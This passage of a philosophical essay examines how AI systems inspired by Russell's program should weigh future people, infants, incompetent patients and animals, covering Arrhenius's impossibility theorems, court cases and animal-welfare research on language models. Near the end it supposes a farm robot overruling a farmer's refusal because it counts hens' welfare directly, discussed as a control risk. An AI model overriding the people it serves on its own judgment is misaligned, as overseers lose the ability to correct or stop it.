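Someone who cares about preferences can question whether there is any value in creating a preference just to satisfy it. Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. We don't seem to have done her any good. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Fehige argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal, so only frustrated preferences affect how good a world is.

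The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, long the best-known preference utilitarian, had suggested something similar in 1980. He compared creating a preference to entering a debt in a ledger; satisfying the preference only cancels the debt. Suppose a woman forms 1,000 preferences of equal strength in her life and satisfies 990. Her ledger ends at −10, although most of us would call her fortunate.

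This rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding people never improves the world in itself. But it implies that an empty planet is better than one full of people like her. A machine that followed the rule would have a strong reason not to kill anyone, because living people want to go on living. It would have a reason to discourage births, though, unless living people's desire for children and descendants outweighed the frustrations those descendants would suffer. Partly because of this problem, Singer came to doubt that preferences could be the whole basis of ethics, and by 2014 he had become a hedonistic utilitarian.

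Singer had also considered counting only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. That removes any duty to create happy people, but it also removes the most obvious objection to conceiving a child who is certain to live briefly and in agony, since the child's existence depends on the decision.

A machine could follow only living people's preferences about who should exist. This approach fits Russell's program best, and many people care about their descendants. But the machine would then give future people no weight of their own, so it would disregard them if living people stopped caring about them.

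### What the impossibility theorems show

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that the difficulty is not just a lack of ingenuity. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, shows that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. A later theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses five conditions. Roughly, they are:

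- If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
- Large gains for enough people can outweigh a slight loss to one person.
- Making one well-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to her new level.
- There is some number of miserable lives that it would be no better to add than any number of lives worth living.
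- Adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking satisfies all five conditions. The last is much easier to accept than a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, because the alternative it rejects includes terrible lives as well as drab ones.

The proofs assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living. Some philosophers deny this, which lets them avoid the conclusions of the original theorems. But similar theorems apply to choices between risky prospects, which include all real policy choices.

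Russell suspects that "we are missing some fundamental axioms" for comparing populations, like those for individual preferences. Arrhenius's results suggest that we already have too many, because the ones we have are inconsistent and adding another can't fix that. A new principle might still help by giving us a reason to give up some of the old ones.

Russell thinks people must solve the problem before machines face it. A machine with enough foresight may consider plans that change the size of the population, as China's government did with its one-child policy. He expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some solutions may limit or reduce the population. But if larger populations are better, we should work much harder on leaving Earth.

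Some philosophers think the problem is not so hard. Knutsson (2024) holds that philosophers have already published largely correct answers, and rejects the common view that we must ensure enormous happy populations. In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists jointly argued that a theory can be acceptable even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A designer can recommend clean energy without a complete theory, because clean energy is good for people on almost any view, but she would need a complete theory to build a machine that could choose between worlds A and Z. This is a good reason not to give a machine that choice.

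### Infants and people who cannot decide

An infant has wants, but no ranking of whole lives for a machine to discover. In a note to *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests extending assistance games to people whose preferences "have not yet been formed". A machine could try to serve the adult the child will become, but upbringing will partly determine what that adult wants. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, which suggests keeping important options available until they can choose for themselves.

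Doctors and judges already use two main standards to make decisions for people who can't make their own. Under *substituted judgment*, the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the *best interests* standard, she chooses what would be best for the patient.

Substituted judgment is clearly based on preferences when the patient once held considered views, but it is unreliable. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined sixteen studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 percent of the time. A machine with good data might predict these choices more accurately.

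The standard becomes strange when the patient has never been able to form such views. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts explained its decision about Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a mental age of under three. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 percent chance of remission, probably for between two and thirteen months. Most patients accept it, but Saikewicz would have suffered its side effects without understanding why. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but had to take his actual incompetence into account, and concluded that doctors should withhold the treatment.

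The decision may well have been humane, but it is hard to believe that the court discovered a preference. In 1981, a New York court rejected this kind of reasoning in the case of another man with a lifelong disability, comparing the question to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?"

The best interests standard avoids the fiction. English law requires decision-makers to consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, so preferences count as evidence but don't settle the decision. Someone has to judge how bad pain is for the patient, or how much another month of life is worth to him. A machine could do this while remaining uncertain and learning from his behavior, as in an assistance game. But it would be uncertain about his welfare rather than his preferences, which departs from Russell's first principle.

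### Animals

Russell says that human preferences already include concern for animals, so a machine that serves people will give animals some weight. He argues that if machines also counted animals' preferences directly, they would give animals more weight than people do, which he finds hard to defend. He blames much of the harm people do to animals on short-sighted decisions that are also bad for people, and he expects machines to help us make better ones.

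He also warns that giving every animal equal weight would be catastrophic, because Antarctic krill outnumber us fifty thousand to one. Few defenders of animals want this. Singer, for example, asks for equal consideration of similar interests, and a krill may have hardly any interests. If a krill counted for a thousandth as much as a person, krill would outweigh humanity fifty to one. At a millionth, krill together would count for a twentieth as much as humanity. So the weights matter, but it doesn't follow that they should be zero.

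Critics call the restriction to humans *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Infants make the charge harder to answer, because a pig can make at least as many choices as a newborn baby, and neither can rank whole lives. If the baby's interests count directly, the designer needs a reason other than mental ability for excluding the pig's. If the baby's interests count only because adults care about it, the interests of a baby nobody cares about would not count.

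The history of slavery also makes Russell's argument look weaker. Suppose slaveholders in 1800 had built a machine to serve only free citizens. A critic who wanted it to count enslaved people's preferences would have been right, even though this meant asking citizens to build a machine that cared more about enslaved people than they did. The cases differ in many ways, but the example shows that it can be wrong to build a machine that cares about others only as much as its makers do.

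Russell replies that machines will adapt if people come to give animals much more weight. That is better than fixing today's attitudes permanently. But animals depend entirely on humans to change other people's minds, whereas enslaved people could help to do so themselves by arguing, escaping and rebelling. Billions of animals will live and die on farms in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much people care about animals now. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters supported a ban on selling eggs and some meat from animals kept in very small enclosures. At the time, most eggs sold in the United States came from caged hens. A machine that learned people's preferences from their votes would give hens more weight than one that learned from their purchases, and many people may want institutions to treat animals better than they themselves do.

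### How animals show what they want

Inverse reinforcement learning was meant partly to model animals, so treating their preferences as inaccessible is odd. Welfare scientists have studied these preferences for decades. In 1965 a British government committee advised against fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages, assuming it would be uncomfortable. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred it to the heavier mesh the committee had favored.

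A simple choice doesn't show how much an animal wants something, so researchers also make animals work for what they want. In 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues tested sixteen farmed mink. Each could leave its cage to reach seven compartments. One was empty, and the others held things such as a pool, a raised platform, toys and an extra nest. The researchers gradually added weights of up to 1.25 kilograms to the doors. The mink worked hardest for the pool, although their ancestors had been bred in captivity for seventy generations. After a day without access to the pool, a stress hormone in their urine rose by about a third, which was statistically similar to the rise after a day without food.

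These methods have familiar limits. An animal may choose food that will make it ill, just as a person may. The door weights show how much a mink values swimming relative to other things it wants, but not how that compares with a farmer's loss of income. A designer would have to supply that comparison, as she would for Alice and Bob.

A better argument for Russell's restriction concerns control. Suppose a robot runs a farm and plans to install nests that would make the farmer worse off by 5 units and the hens better off by 8. The farmer understands the plan and says no. A robot that counts only his preferences obeys, but one that also counts the hens directly calculates a net gain of 3 and has a reason to overrule him, because it learns nothing new about the hens from his refusal. Overruling him might be good for these hens, but a robot with mistaken beliefs about animals would be equally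 hard to stop. A designer could reduce the danger by giving the robot firm welfare rules, such as a ban on cages, while still requiring it to accept shutdown.

### Including animals in AI design

Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, called for a new field of research on how AI affects animals. Some systems affect them by design, such as those that manage factory farms. Others do so by accident, as when a self-driving car hits a deer, or by spreading attitudes learned from human writing. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, reviewed 77 courses on AI or computer ethics and found none that discussed animals. Only 7 of more than 200 papers and books did, along with one of 72 statements of AI principles, issued by the Serbian government. The welfare of conscious machines, which were still hypothetical, came up far more often.

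Researchers have since begun to test how language models treat animals. Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, built a trial system that scored two chatbots' answers for truthfulness and consideration for animals. In 2025 Artūrs Kanepajs and colleagues released a larger test, AnimalHarmBench, with 2,500 questions combining fifty kinds of animal with fifty ethical situations. They found significant differences between models and between kinds of animal. Tse (2025), in *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals*, argues that chatbots and robots currently set back animal welfare but could come to advance it.

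In 2025, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues found that language models usually recognized speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. The models often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify the same harm to other animals. We should expect roughly this from systems that learn from people, and it supports the critics' worry that machines will reproduce human attitudes rather than improve on them.

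In the same study, the models tended to favor an animal over a human when researchers described the animal as more mentally capable. People who want machines to stop discriminating by species will have to decide whether that is progress. A machine that ranked beings by mental ability might treat pigs better, but it could also give less protection to infants and people like Joseph Saikewicz.
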